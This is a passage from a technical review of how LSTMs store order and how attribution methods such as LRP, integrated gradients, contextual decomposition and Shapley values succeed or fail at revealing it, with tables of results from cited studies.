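| Words drawn at random, all equally likely | 10 |
| English text with all words shuffled | 20 |
| English text in shuffled chunks of 5 or 10 words | 40 |
| English text in shuffled chunks of 50 words | 60 |
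| Ordinary English text | 160 |

With more units, every network trained on some form of English eventually handled 300 words. Networks trained on equally likely words could still handle only 10, even with 800 units. Liu and colleagues suggest that English offers partial ways of reducing the error, such as guessing frequent words, which lead training towards the full solution. Consistent with this, accuracy on held-out English rose before accuracy on the rare words, but they leave the explanation open.

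### A cell that tracks position in a line

Counters also appear in networks that nobody trained to count. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. This helps predict where a line will end.

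The cell could produce this behaviour by subtracting a small amount at each character, or by keeping its forget gate slightly below 1 so that the value decays. Such decay makes an exact counter inaccurate, but here it would indicate position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) proposes a related code for recurrent networks that repeat words, in which the stored pattern both shrinks and rotates as the sequence goes on.

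Other cells were active inside quotation marks or brackets. One tracked a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then work on longer ones.

Karpathy and colleagues also found cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, and called them nearly perfect integrators. That threshold is too low to show that the cells were nearly perfect, because a cell whose gate stays at 0.9 loses almost everything within 100 steps. Their evidence for the line cell comes from plotting its value over the text. They did not alter the cell to see whether the predicted line breaks moved.

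### A probe for word order

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a network's final memory stores the order of its inputs. They trained an auto-encoder, in which one LSTM turns a sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) and a second LSTM is trained to rebuild the sentence from it. They then trained a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, to predict which of two words came first in the sentence, given the sentence vector and the vectors of both words.

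The data came from 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each pair of words appeared once in the correct order and once reversed, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Adi and colleagues tried sentence vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 numbers. The largest gave 91% accuracy, although accuracy improved little beyond 500.

For comparison, they also made sentence vectors by averaging the word vectors. An average is the same whatever order the words are in, so it cannot store their order. The probe still reached 70% accuracy with these vectors. When they removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by just about three points. The probe had learned which words usually come early in an English sentence. For instance, "the" tends to come before its noun.

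Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence to remove this help, then repeated the test with the same encoders. They also tested skip-thought vectors, which come from a GRU trained to predict neighbouring sentences.

| Sentence vector | Numbers in the vector | Original sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM auto-encoder | 1,000 | 91% | slightly lower |
| Average of word vectors | 100 to 1,000 | up to 70% | about 50% |
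| Skip-thought (GRU) | 4,800 | 81.1% | 76.5% |

The GRU's lower score does not show that GRUs store order less well, because it had a different training task and different training text.

### What a probe's success proves

In a shuffled sentence, knowing what two words are gives no clue to their order, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the sentence vector. The LSTM's result with shuffled sentences is strong evidence that its final memory stores order in the sense defined at the start, with the trained probe as the fixed rule. The 91% accuracy on ordinary sentences is weaker evidence on its own, because word statistics account for part of that accuracy.

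A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Adi and colleagues, for example, scored the rebuilt sentences with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference. When they shuffled the input, the score of the auto-encoder with 1,000-number vectors fell from 32.5 to 8.2, while the probe remained nearly as accurate. The vector still contained the order of the shuffled words, but the second LSTM could no longer turn it into the right sentence.

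A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there. An LSTM with random starting weights already forgets, so its cells usually end at different values for AB and BA, at least if both symbols are recent. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) froze an LSTM's random starting weights, trained only a classifier on top, and compared the result with a fully trained network. One of their languages was aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of 41 to 500.

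| Invalid strings | Whole network trained | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| A few edits away from a valid string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Right order, slightly wrong counts | 74.4% | 74.5% |

These are averages over ten runs. On random strings, the untrained LSTM scores almost as well as the trained one, partly because most random strings have their letters in the wrong order and are easy to reject. On the hardest strings, training the LSTM did not improve the average score, although the best trained run reached 87.5%. Dave and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to tanh, which hides the cell's count from the classifier.

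A probe therefore needs at least two controls, one that removes the clues in the words themselves and one that repeats the test on an untrained network. Adi and colleagues include only the first, so their study can't show how much of the 91% is due to the LSTM's training. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the wrong kind of probe can miss order that is present.

### The gist of a list without its order

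Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, reached an apparently opposite result with a much larger LSTM. It had three layers and 182 million weights, and was trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They gave it short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and then reads the list again. The second list had the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a different order, or new nouns.

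They measured each noun's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave it. A noun with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and less likely nouns have more. If the network stores the nouns in the list, their surprisal should be lower when they appear again. If it also stores their order, surprisal should be lower for the identical list than for the rearranged one.

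With 26 words and punctuation marks between the lists, the LSTM's surprisal fell by about 5%, and only when the nouns were related, like "robin, sparrow, heron". With four between them, it fell by 4% to 5% for short lists of unrelated nouns and by up to 12% for related ones. Rearranging the nouns made hardly any difference. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM kept the gist of the list, weighted towards its first items, but not the order.

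They compared the LSTM with transformers, which can directly access every earlier word within a fixed range instead of compressing the text into one memory. The table gives the surprisal of the second list as a percentage of the surprisal of the first, for lists of ten unrelated nouns.

| Second list | Transformer trained on the same articles | GPT-2, trained on far more text |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 88% | 2% |
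| Rearranged | 92% | 58% |
| New nouns | 99% | 96% |

The transformer in the middle column predicted ordinary text about as well as the LSTM did, so it is the fairer comparison. It also remembered the order, but the effect was only four points. GPT-2 shows how much training on a larger collection of text can improve this memory, but Armeni and colleagues did not train an LSTM on that collection. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) later used the same test to study how this ability develops in transformers.

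### Why the two results differ

The LSTM that seemed to lack order information was the larger of the two, so size cannot explain why Adi and colleagues found it and Armeni and colleagues did not. Elapsed time explains only part of the difference. Adi and colleagues took the vector as soon as the sentence ended, whereas Armeni and colleagues' language model had to keep the list while it read on. But with three nouns and a gap of four, each noun reappeared after only about ten words and commas. Armeni and colleagues cite Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) as finding that LSTM language models use the order of roughly the last 50 words.

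The training task probably matters more. An auto-encoder that loses the order of its words can't rebuild the sentence, so every training example rewards it for keeping order. Word order helps a language model mostly through grammar and common phrases. Its training text seldom repeats a list of nouns in the same order, so remembering that order would rarely improve its predictions.

The tests also measure different things. Adi and colleagues' probe received two words and had to supply one bit, their order. Armeni and colleagues' LSTM had to show that it remembered order by predicting specific nouns from a vocabulary of more than 267,000 words. If a network remembers all ten nouns perfectly but not their order, it must choose among nine after the first noun, then eight, and so on, which leaves about two bits of uncertainty per noun on average. Memory for order would remove that uncertainty.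 But it would barely improve the predictions of a network that can hardly recall the nouns, and the LSTM's surprisal fell by 12% at most. The test could therefore have missed a weak memory for order.

Armeni and colleagues deliberately studied the network's predictions and not its internal state. Their result shows that the order of the nouns had little effect on what the LSTM predicted, but its cells could still have held a strong record of that order which the network did not use. Testing this would require probing the memory, with shuffled lists and an untrained LSTM as controls.

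## 2017 to 2020: heatmaps tested on networks known to store order

Attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to one output. They are hard to check when nobody knows how the network reached its answer, so researchers tested them on tasks with known solutions and, in one case, on LSTMs with weights set by hand. The results depended largely on whether information about order had entered the memory through a gate.

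### Where the credit goes missing

If an LSTM cell starts at zero, its final value is the same kind of sum as Mamba's, with each write multiplied by all later forget gates. The sum has one term for each input, so it looks like a ready-made explanation. For the sequence AB, A's term is f_B·w_A and B's is w_B. In the earlier example, where the writes are 0.8 and −0.8 and the forget gates are 0.5, A's term is 0.4 and B's is −0.8, which add up to the final value of −0.4.

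But B both writes −0.8 and halves the value A left in the cell. Without B, the cell would have ended at 0.8, so B lowered it by 1.2. The sum attributes only 0.8 of this to B, and the other 0.4 appears as a smaller score for A.

A reset is the extreme case. Suppose B writes nothing and clears the cell, so that AB ends at 0 and BA at 0.8. For AB, both terms are zero, so B gets no credit, although the reset is the only reason the two orders differ.

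Input gates raise the same problem, because each write to a cell is the product of the input gate i and the candidate value g. In the two-cell circuit that detects an A before a B, A opens the input gate of cell 2 and B supplies the candidate value. An explanation that treats the gate as a fixed multiplier attributes all of the cell's final value of 0.9995 to B and none to A, although without the A that value would have been 0.0005.

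### Scores from the unrolled sum

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used this sum to score the words in a text. They compared it with a simpler method that scores a word by how much tanh(c) changed when the network read it. In the simpler method, word j gets

o(T)·[tanh(c(j)) − tanh(c(j−1))],

multiplied by the output weights for the class in question. The other method first multiplies each of the two cell values by all the forget gates that come after it, so that a word's score reflects only what is left at the end.

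For AB with an open output gate, the simpler method gives A 0.66 and B −1.04, while the unrolled sum gives A 0.38 and B −0.76. Both pairs add up to −0.38, which is tanh(−0.4). The simpler method includes the forgetting B causes in B's score, while the unrolled sum subtracts it from A's.

To compare the methods, Murdoch and Szlam extracted phrases that consistently scored high for one class, then built a classifier that only looked for those phrases. The better the scores, the closer this classifier's accuracy should be to the LSTM's.

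| | Yelp reviews | Movie reviews | Questions about movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Phrases from the unrolled sum | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Phrases from changes in the cell | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

The unrolled sum did best on two of the three datasets. Murdoch and Szlam explain that the simpler method gives high scores to words that the LSTM soon forgets. In a long review, these scores evidently do more harm than the misplaced credit for forgetting. The phrase classifier also ignores context, so it counted "witty dialogue" as praise in a review that went on to complain about how the film treated that dialogue.

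### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. When a unit's value z_j is a weighted sum of earlier values z_i, each of these gets a share in proportion to its term:

R_i = R_j · z_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The shares add up to what was distributed, apart from what ε and the offsets absorb. This property is called conservation.

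There is no obvious way to divide relevance between the gate i and the candidate g in a product such as i·g. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, assigned all of it to the candidate and none to the gate. They argued that the gate's influence is already counted, because it determined how much of the candidate got through and therefore how much relevance the candidate receives. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adopted the same rule for LSTMs.

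In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) worked out how this rule assigns relevance in a cell whose candidates depend only on the current input. Each write receives relevance in proportion to its size multiplied by all later forget gates. These products are the terms of the unrolled sum, so LRP gives a write less relevance when later forget gates shrink it.

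LRP heatmaps show order better when it passes through the candidate value. In the 1997 mechanism with g = tanh(x + 2h), an X followed by a Y leaves the cell at 1.04. LRP traces the feedback from the second candidate back to the first symbol and gives X about 2.01 and Y about −0.97. For YX, Y gets −2.01 and X gets 0.97. The heatmap reflects the order because the first symbol's score is about twice as large in magnitude as the second's in both cases.

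### Two networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of two LSTMs by hand so that both always give the right answer on the same task. The input is a string of a's, b's, c's and d's, and the answer is "true" if the string contains the subsequence ab, bc, cd or dc.

The first network has seven cells that act as counters. Four of them count the a's, b's, c's and d's. The other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the four pairs, and each has an input gate that opens only if the network has already counted a suitable earlier symbol. For b, the gate is

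i₅(t) = σ(100·h₁(t−1) − 50),

where h₁ comes from the cell that counts a's. This is the conditional input gate of 1997. Nothing decays, and each count raises a cell by tanh(0.7) = 0.604. The score for "true" is the sum of the hidden values of the last three cells.

The second network simulates a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads. Each cell stands for a combination of a state and the symbol just read, and only one cell is active at a time. With the weights in Hao's appendix, the forget gate is shut at every step, so the network rebuilds its memory from scratch. The candidate depends only on the current symbol. The input gates use the old hidden state to select the cell that matches the new state, so all the network's information about earlier symbols passes through these gates.

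Hao applied five attribution methods to both networks:

- *Occlusion* replaces one symbol's input with zeros and measures how much the output falls.
- *Saliency* takes the derivative of the output with respect to the input at one step, summed over all four numbers that code a symbol.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies each derivative by the input's value, so only the symbol actually present counts.
- *Integrated gradients* averages these derivatives while the whole input grows from zeros to its actual values, then multiplies by the input.
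- *LRP* uses the rule that gives gates nothing.

### What each method highlighted

The string acb is "true" because of its a and b, and the c plays no part. The counter network's published weights give it a score of 0.53 and lead to these attributions:

| Method | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Saliency | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
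| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

LRP assigns no relevance to the a, as Hao found in the heatmaps for the counter network. The a only opens a gate, and the cell that determines the score gets its value from the b. Because a is never second in any of the four pairs, LRP can never assign it relevance in this network.

Integrated gradients give nearly the opposite result. As the inputs grow from zero, the gate stays shut until they reach almost 90% of their full size. By then b's candidate value is close to its final level, so almost all of the rise in the output happens as the gate opens, and the method credits that to the a. Occlusion gives each symbol the full 0.53, because the output depends on both being present.

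Saliency highlights the irrelevant c because it also measures the effect of symbols that are absent at that step. Adding a little a or b there would raise the score, and both derivatives count towards the c's saliency. Hao found that saliency generally favoured symbols near the end of the string.

Repeated symbols also cause problems. In aacb, neither occlusion nor gradient × input gives either a any credit. Occlusion fails because removing one a makes hardly any difference while the other remains, and gradient × input fails because two a's open the gate so far that its slope is practically zero.

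The automaton network produced very different heatmaps for the same task. Saliency, gradient × input and LRP highlighted only the last symbol, as expected, because with every forget gate at 0, only the last write remains in the unrolled sum. Integrated gradients gave erratic results.

When Hao occluded a symbol by replacing it with zeros, this also erased everything before it, because the network's hidden state became zero, as it is at the start of a new string. In aacb, occluding the first a leaves acb, which is still "true", so that a gets no score, but occluding the c leaves only b, which is not "true", so the c gets one.

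None of these scores states the rule itself. The counter network gives ba a score of zero, and occluding either symbol leaves it at zero, so the heatmap is blank. It cannot reveal that the right symbols were present in the wrong order. (Later methods assign scores to pairs of inputs.)

### The removal test

For a numerical comparison, Hao took 100 random strings that the networks classified as "true" and repeatedly removed the symbol with the highest score, recalculating the heatmap each time, until none of the four pairs was left. The table gives the average share of the string that had to be removed, so lower is better.

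| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random removal | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients perform almost optimally on the counter network but hardly better than chance on the automaton network. Four of the five methods fail on the automaton network, even though both networks compute the same answers. An engineer with only a trained network does not know in advance which of the two it resembles.

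A heatmap can miss one symbol of a pair and still do well on this test, because removing either symbol breaks the pair. LRP gives the symbol "a" no score, yet does about as well as gradient × input. A good result on a removal test is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap has found both symbols.

### Saturation

A gate or tanh is saturated when it is so close to its limit that small changes in its input barely change its output. Hao varied u from 0.6 to 64 in the counter network's write, tanh(u), without changing any classification. As u rose, the gradient-based scores shifted away from the a, because the network's weights made the a saturate the gate. One a opens the gate to 98.2% at u = 0.7 and to 99.97% at u = 0.8. The gate's slope almost vanishes between these settings, so gradient × input for the a in accb falls from 0.24 to 0.004.

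At u = 8, gradient × input gave a blank heatmap. Integrated gradients still worked at u = 64, but their heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed visibly, even though the writes in those networks differ by less than 0.001. In theory, gradient-based methods give identical heatmaps for any two networks that compute exactly the same function. Hao's networks compute slightly different functions, so they do not contradict the theorem, but they show that its guarantee does not extend to functions that are almost the same.

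LRP has a different weakness. Hao tested it on a third network, a single cell that goes up for each a and down for each b to decide whether a string has more a's. Whenever the count returned to zero, LRP gave no score to anything before that point, because it works backwards one step at a time and a cell value of zero has no share of the score to pass back to earlier inputs.

Hao checked this by opening the gates less fully, so that the count no longer returned to exactly zero. With gates at 0.982, only 0.2% of the 1,000 test strings had a blank beginning, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. With gates at 0.999, accuracy was 100% and 22% of the strings had a blank beginning. With gates even closer to 1, the share of strings with a blank beginning rose to 99.8%.

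Hao's fourth network predicts which bracket must close next. On this task, LRP was the only method that reliably highlighted the matching bracket. The gradient-based methods gave only zeros because of saturation. The network retrieves the earlier bracket through the candidate value, where LRP can trace it.

### Do the failures carry over to trained networks?

Hao's weights are extreme. Training rarely produces gates as sharp as σ(100h − 50), and an LSTM that clears every cell at every step doesn't use the long memory that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed it to have. Gradients could pass more easily through a trained network with half-open gates. Hao's results prove that heatmaps can fail on an LSTM that stores order, but they don't show how often this happens.

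A year earlier, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) had reported much better results for LRP on trained LSTMs. In one test, a single-cell network reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked as relevant by their place in the input, and outputs either their sum or the first minus the second. Only subtraction requires the network to distinguish the first number from the second. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14.

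For subtraction, a good method should give the first number a score that rises with its size, the second a score that falls with its size, and the distractors a score of zero. Perfect values in the table would be 100%, −100% and 100%.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
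| LRP, gate gets nothing | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, gate gets half | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, shares in proportion to size and sign | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| LRP, shares in proportion to size only | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's memory into the part due to a chosen word or phrase and the part due to everything else. Contextual decomposition and occlusion were both almost perfect on addition and failed only when order mattered. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks' training never included a sequence with just one relevant number.

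The good result for LRP holds for LSTMs with one cell. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that LRP did worse when they added more cells, and they suspect that the larger networks also used their gates to store the numbers. The unrolled sum implies that credit disappears when networks do this.

LRP also did well on a trained LSTM with 60 units per direction that classified the sentiment of movie reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-scoring words. On a scale where random removal is 0% and removal guided by occlusion is 100%, LRP reached 97%, gradient × input 66% and plain gradients 35%. This test provides little evidence about order, since a few strong words usually determine the sentiment.

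*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also cites the 2018 study of hybrid documents, in which LRP was one of the two best methods for finding the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. Both methods used the rule that assigns no relevance to gates.

### An LSTM redesigned for explanation

Arras and colleagues also changed the LSTM itself to make LRP's job easier. They fixed the forget gate at 1, so that credit would not fade with time. They made the candidate value positive, so that writes could not cancel, and let it depend only on the current input. The input and output gates could depend only on the hidden state. In a stricter version without an output gate, the cell becomes

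c(t) = c(t−1) + i(h(t−1))·g(x(t)).

This removes two of the three ways an LSTM can store order. Nothing is forgotten, and the candidate gets no feedback, so order can enter the cell only through the input gate.

They trained this version on a simple game in which an agent moves left or right along a line to collect coins, which count only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. The LSTM read a record of the whole game and had to predict the final reward. This task amounts to counting the B's that come after an A, and the network learned the 1997 solution. It stored the moneybag pickup in memory and used that to open the input gate of a coin counter.

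When LRP assigned no relevance to the gates, the coins received all the credit and the moneybag none. This trained network, which had an unusual design, showed the same failure that Hao would produce by hand a year later. When Arras and colleagues let some relevance through the gates, the moneybag and the moves that led to it appeared in the heatmap. They show this for individual games and do not measure how often it happens.

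The two-cell circuit for "A before B" shows how this repair works. If the gate gets half of the final value of 1, B is left with 0.5. The gate's 0.5 is then divided between the two terms that set it, +15.2 from the A and −7.6 from the offset. A receives 0.5 × 15.2/7.6 = 1.0, and the offset receives −0.5. The A is now visible, but it scores twice as much as B because of an arbitrary choice of shares and the size of the offset.

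None of the rules tried did well on both the subtraction test and the moneybag test. Two found the moneybag but had failed the subtraction test on standard LSTMs, and the one that passed the subtraction test missed the moneybag.

### A trained network with an ordered-pair rule

The closest later test of heatmaps for order is *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The researchers considered Hao's networks too different from those in normal use, so they planted a rule in real data and trained an ordinary bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text forwards and backwards. They added two new words, #0 and #1, to copies of some training texts. The label was 0 if #0 came first and 1 if #1 came first, whatever the text said. They also put one of the two words alone into other training texts without changing the label, so neither word was informative by itself.

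The trained LSTMs followed the planted rules on at least 99.8% of new texts, while LSTMs trained on the original data were right half the time. Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the two highest-scoring words in each text were #0 or #1. A precision of 0.5 means a method finds one of these two words per text on average.

| Method | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | Wikipedia comments |
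|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

LIME masks random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Three of the four methods usually found both words, so heatmaps of trained LSTMs are much better than the results on Hao's automaton network suggest. But the results did not carry over to BERT, a transformer trained on the same data, where the length of the gradient scored at least 0.96 and gradient × input scored no more than 0.50.

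Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, and all their results come from a single training run. They checked the planted rule on texts with exactly one #0 and one #1, where a network can succeed by remembering only one of them. Training on texts with a single planted word should discourage this, but the check included no such texts. Even a perfect score means only that a method found the two words, and Bastings and colleagues point out that such scores do not show how inputs interact.

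### The same choice in newer models

The question of how to treat gates came up again with Mamba. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, treated the input-dependent parameters of Mamba's memory as constants. They showed that gradient × input otherwise breaks conservation, because the parameters' dependence on the input adds an extra term. Freezing the parameters removes that term, but it also leaves the effect of a later input on an earlier one's contribution out of the explanation. They divided the credit equally between the memory's output and a separate gate that multiplies it, which worked better in their tests than freezing one of the two.

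Conservation alone does not settle how to divide a product, since any shares that add up to the total satisfy it. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the parameters a share of the credit throughout. Their method explains how the output differs from its value on a reference input. When both factors of a product ab change, the difference is

Δ(ab) = b₀·Δa + a₀·Δb + Δa·Δb,

where a₀ and b₀ are the reference values. Each factor gets the term that depends on its own change, and the last term is split in half.

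The same rule can be applied to the LSTM cell from the beginning of this section, with a reference input that writes nothing and forgets nothing. In AB, the product f_B·w_A goes from 1 × 0 to 0.5 × 0.8. The write gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the forget gate gets −0.2. Adding B's own write of −0.8 gives these scores:

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, gates frozen | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| AB, gates share the credit | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
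| A, then a B that only clears the cell, gates frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then a B that only clears the cell, gates share the credit | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The reset, which was invisible at first, now has a score. Kakati and Puhan tested their method only on image classifiers, comparing it with MambaLRP by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the effect. Their method did significantly better when they replaced the pixels with an average colour, and about as well when they used a blurred version of the image.

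They also found that scores that add up exactly do not predict the effects of intervening on the network. The same is true in the small example, where B's share in AB is −1.0 but removing B would change the cell by 1.2.

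## 2018 to 2025: scores for combinations and for position

A heatmap can highlight both symbols of a pair without showing whether their order matters. Suppose model P outputs 1 if an A comes before a B, and model Q outputs 1 if both symbols are present in any order. On the input AB, both models output 1, and deleting either symbol changes the output to 0, so no method that only deletes symbols from AB can tell the models apart. Reordering the input to BA distinguishes them, because P then outputs 0 while Q still outputs 1.

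### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for sharing out the payoff of a cooperative game, and researchers now use it to turn deletions into scores. The inputs are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The same number comes from adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and averaging how much the output changes when i joins. This random order has nothing to do with the order of the sequence, since each input always appears in its own place.

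For AB, the output is 0 until both symbols are present. Whichever symbol is added second raises the output to 1, so each symbol has a Shapley value of ½ in both P and Q. For BA, model P always outputs 0, so both Shapley values are 0.

The same thing happens with trained LSTMs. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, trained four-layer LSTMs on three tasks with sequences of eight symbols. The first network had to detect whether a sequence began with two identical symbols, the second whether it had two identical neighbours anywhere, and the third whether any symbol occurred twice. On sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, the correct answer is yes in all three tasks. Although order is irrelevant to the third task, the ordinary Shapley values for these sequences were the same for all three networks, equal for the first two symbols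 and zero for the rest.

### Splitting the memory between a phrase and the rest

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to score combinations of words by looking inside the LSTM. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits every cell value and hidden state into two parts,

c(t) = β^c(t) + γ^c(t) and h(t) = β(t) + γ(t),

where β is due to a chosen phrase alone and γ is everything that involves other words.

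To carry the split through a gate, the method writes the gate as a sum of contributions from the current input, the two parts of the old hidden state, and the offset. Because σ is not additive, the method averages each contribution over the different orders in which the terms could be added, much as a Shapley value does, but always adds the offset first. It splits the candidate value in the same way, then multiplies the two sums term by term. A product goes to β if both its factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from an offset. All other products go to γ.

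The interaction score of a phrase is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. It captures effects like the one in the two-cell circuit for "A before B", where the offset alone would open cell 2's input gate to 0.0005 when the B arrives, and the stored A adds the other 0.999.

| Chosen phrase | Share of cell 2's final value |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0.0005 |
| A and B together | 0.9995 |

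The interaction score is 0.9995 − 0 − 0.0005 = 0.999. Contextual decomposition correctly assigns almost all the credit to the combination, whereas LRP gave it all to the B.

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs that classify the sentiment of reviews. For single words, they compared its scores with the word weights of a logistic regression, a much simpler model. They also found movie reviews containing a long passage whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

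| Method | Correlation with word weights, movie reviews | Correlation with word weights, Yelp | Separation of opposing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's word scores | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The advantage is clearest for passages. In "used to be my favorite", only contextual decomposition scored "favorite" as positive. With the other methods, the rest of the sentence affected the word's score.

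Interaction scores also reflected negation. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of each negated phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracted the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates. The results for positive and negative negations were clearly separate, while those from occlusion overlapped around zero.

Contextual decomposition can only approximate a word's effect on the output, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out. The study uses the method to measure how strongly words depend on each other.

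### Interaction is not order

A large interaction score shows that the output needs both symbols, but not that their order matters. The models for P and Q both need both symbols. The circuit above computes P. Adding a mirror-image pair of cells, in which a B opens the gate for a later A, and summing the two results turns it into a circuit for Q. On AB, the new cells contribute almost nothing, so the interaction score is still 0.999.

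An interaction score of zero doesn't rule out that the cell stores order, either. In the earlier example of a cell with a constant forget gate of 0.5 and writes of 0.8 and −0.8, the separate contributions of A and B add up to their joint contribution, so the interaction score is zero even though the cell's sign shows which symbol came last. Because the gate is constant, contextual decomposition doesn't attribute it to any phrase and counts the fading of A as part of A's own score.

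The negation results have the same gap, because Murdoch and colleagues never moved the "not". Lu and Datta tested something close to this in transformers by adding phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of short reviews, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". The accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT on positive reviews fell from 100%, or nearly 100%, to 85%. It stayed at 96% or above when a comma separated the two parts or the phrase came first. For these two models, whether "not" was next to "good" evidently mattered more than whether it came before "good". RoBERTa did not make these mistakes.

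### Scores by position, without reordering

Two other methods apply Shapley values to recurrent networks and keep track of each input's position. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) scored the events in a customer's history for a network that detects bank account takeovers. When the network raised an alarm, the latest event accounted for 41% of its score on average, and 90% of the sequence could be cut because older events had little effect. This shows how far back the events that influence the network go, but the method never changes their order.

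In *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, Dickinson and Meyer (2022) trained three LSTMs to predict properties of peptides, short chains of amino acids. They computed Shapley values for every peptide in a test set and averaged them for each amino acid at each position. For one immune-system protein in macaques, the averages showed a preference for serine or threonine at position 2, which matches earlier laboratory results.

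This averaging can separate P from Q if the test set contains both orders. In P, an A scores ½ when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, while in Q it scores ½ in both places. The method has the advantage of using only real sequences, but those with an A in first place may differ from the others in many other ways, so a high score can reflect the inputs that usually appear alongside the one being scored. Dickinson and Meyer checked for this by splitting the scores according to the inputs at other positions. In the macaque model, for example, the score of one amino acid in the first two positions often depended on its neighbour.

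### Separate scores for presence and order

Lu and Datta's own method doubles the number of players, so each input has an occurrence score for being present and an order score for being in its place. To treat the places of some inputs as missing, the method shuffles those inputs among themselves and averages the model's outputs over the shuffles.

With two symbols, the place of one determines the place of the other, so order is lost only when both places are missing. P's output for the two symbols is then ½, the average of its outputs for AB and BA. With these values, the Shapley formula for four players gives the following scores.

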